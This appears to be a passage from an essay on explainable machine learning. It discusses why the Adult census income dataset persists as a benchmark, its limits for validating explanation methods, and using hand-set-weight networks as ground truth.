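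Researchers still use the old data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports results on both versions because the old one is standard despite its known problems. Tan and colleagues (2026) used the old version, as did Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, which investigates whether language models can stand in for human participants in studies of explanations. In one comparison, they set GPT-5's accuracy on an Adult task beside published results for people. Old benchmarks persist partly because a new result is easier to interpret next to earlier ones on the same data.

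### What census records can test

Unlike most artificial data, census records mix numbers with categories and contain real correlations. Their overlapping columns also provide a partial check on a method's results. If a method gives education two separate influences, or gives the sampling weight an important role, that result needs explaining before anyone relies on it.

Census income data can't show whether a formula has captured what a trained network computes, because nobody knows the correct answer. A formula in which income rises with education and hours worked looks convincing because pay tends to rise with both. A formula fitted to the labels would look just as convincing, even if the network computed something else.

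A network with hand-set weights, run on the same census records, would provide a known answer to check explanations against. If the network used only weekly hours and marital status, a good method should return those two features and leave out "husband", however closely that category tracks marital status.
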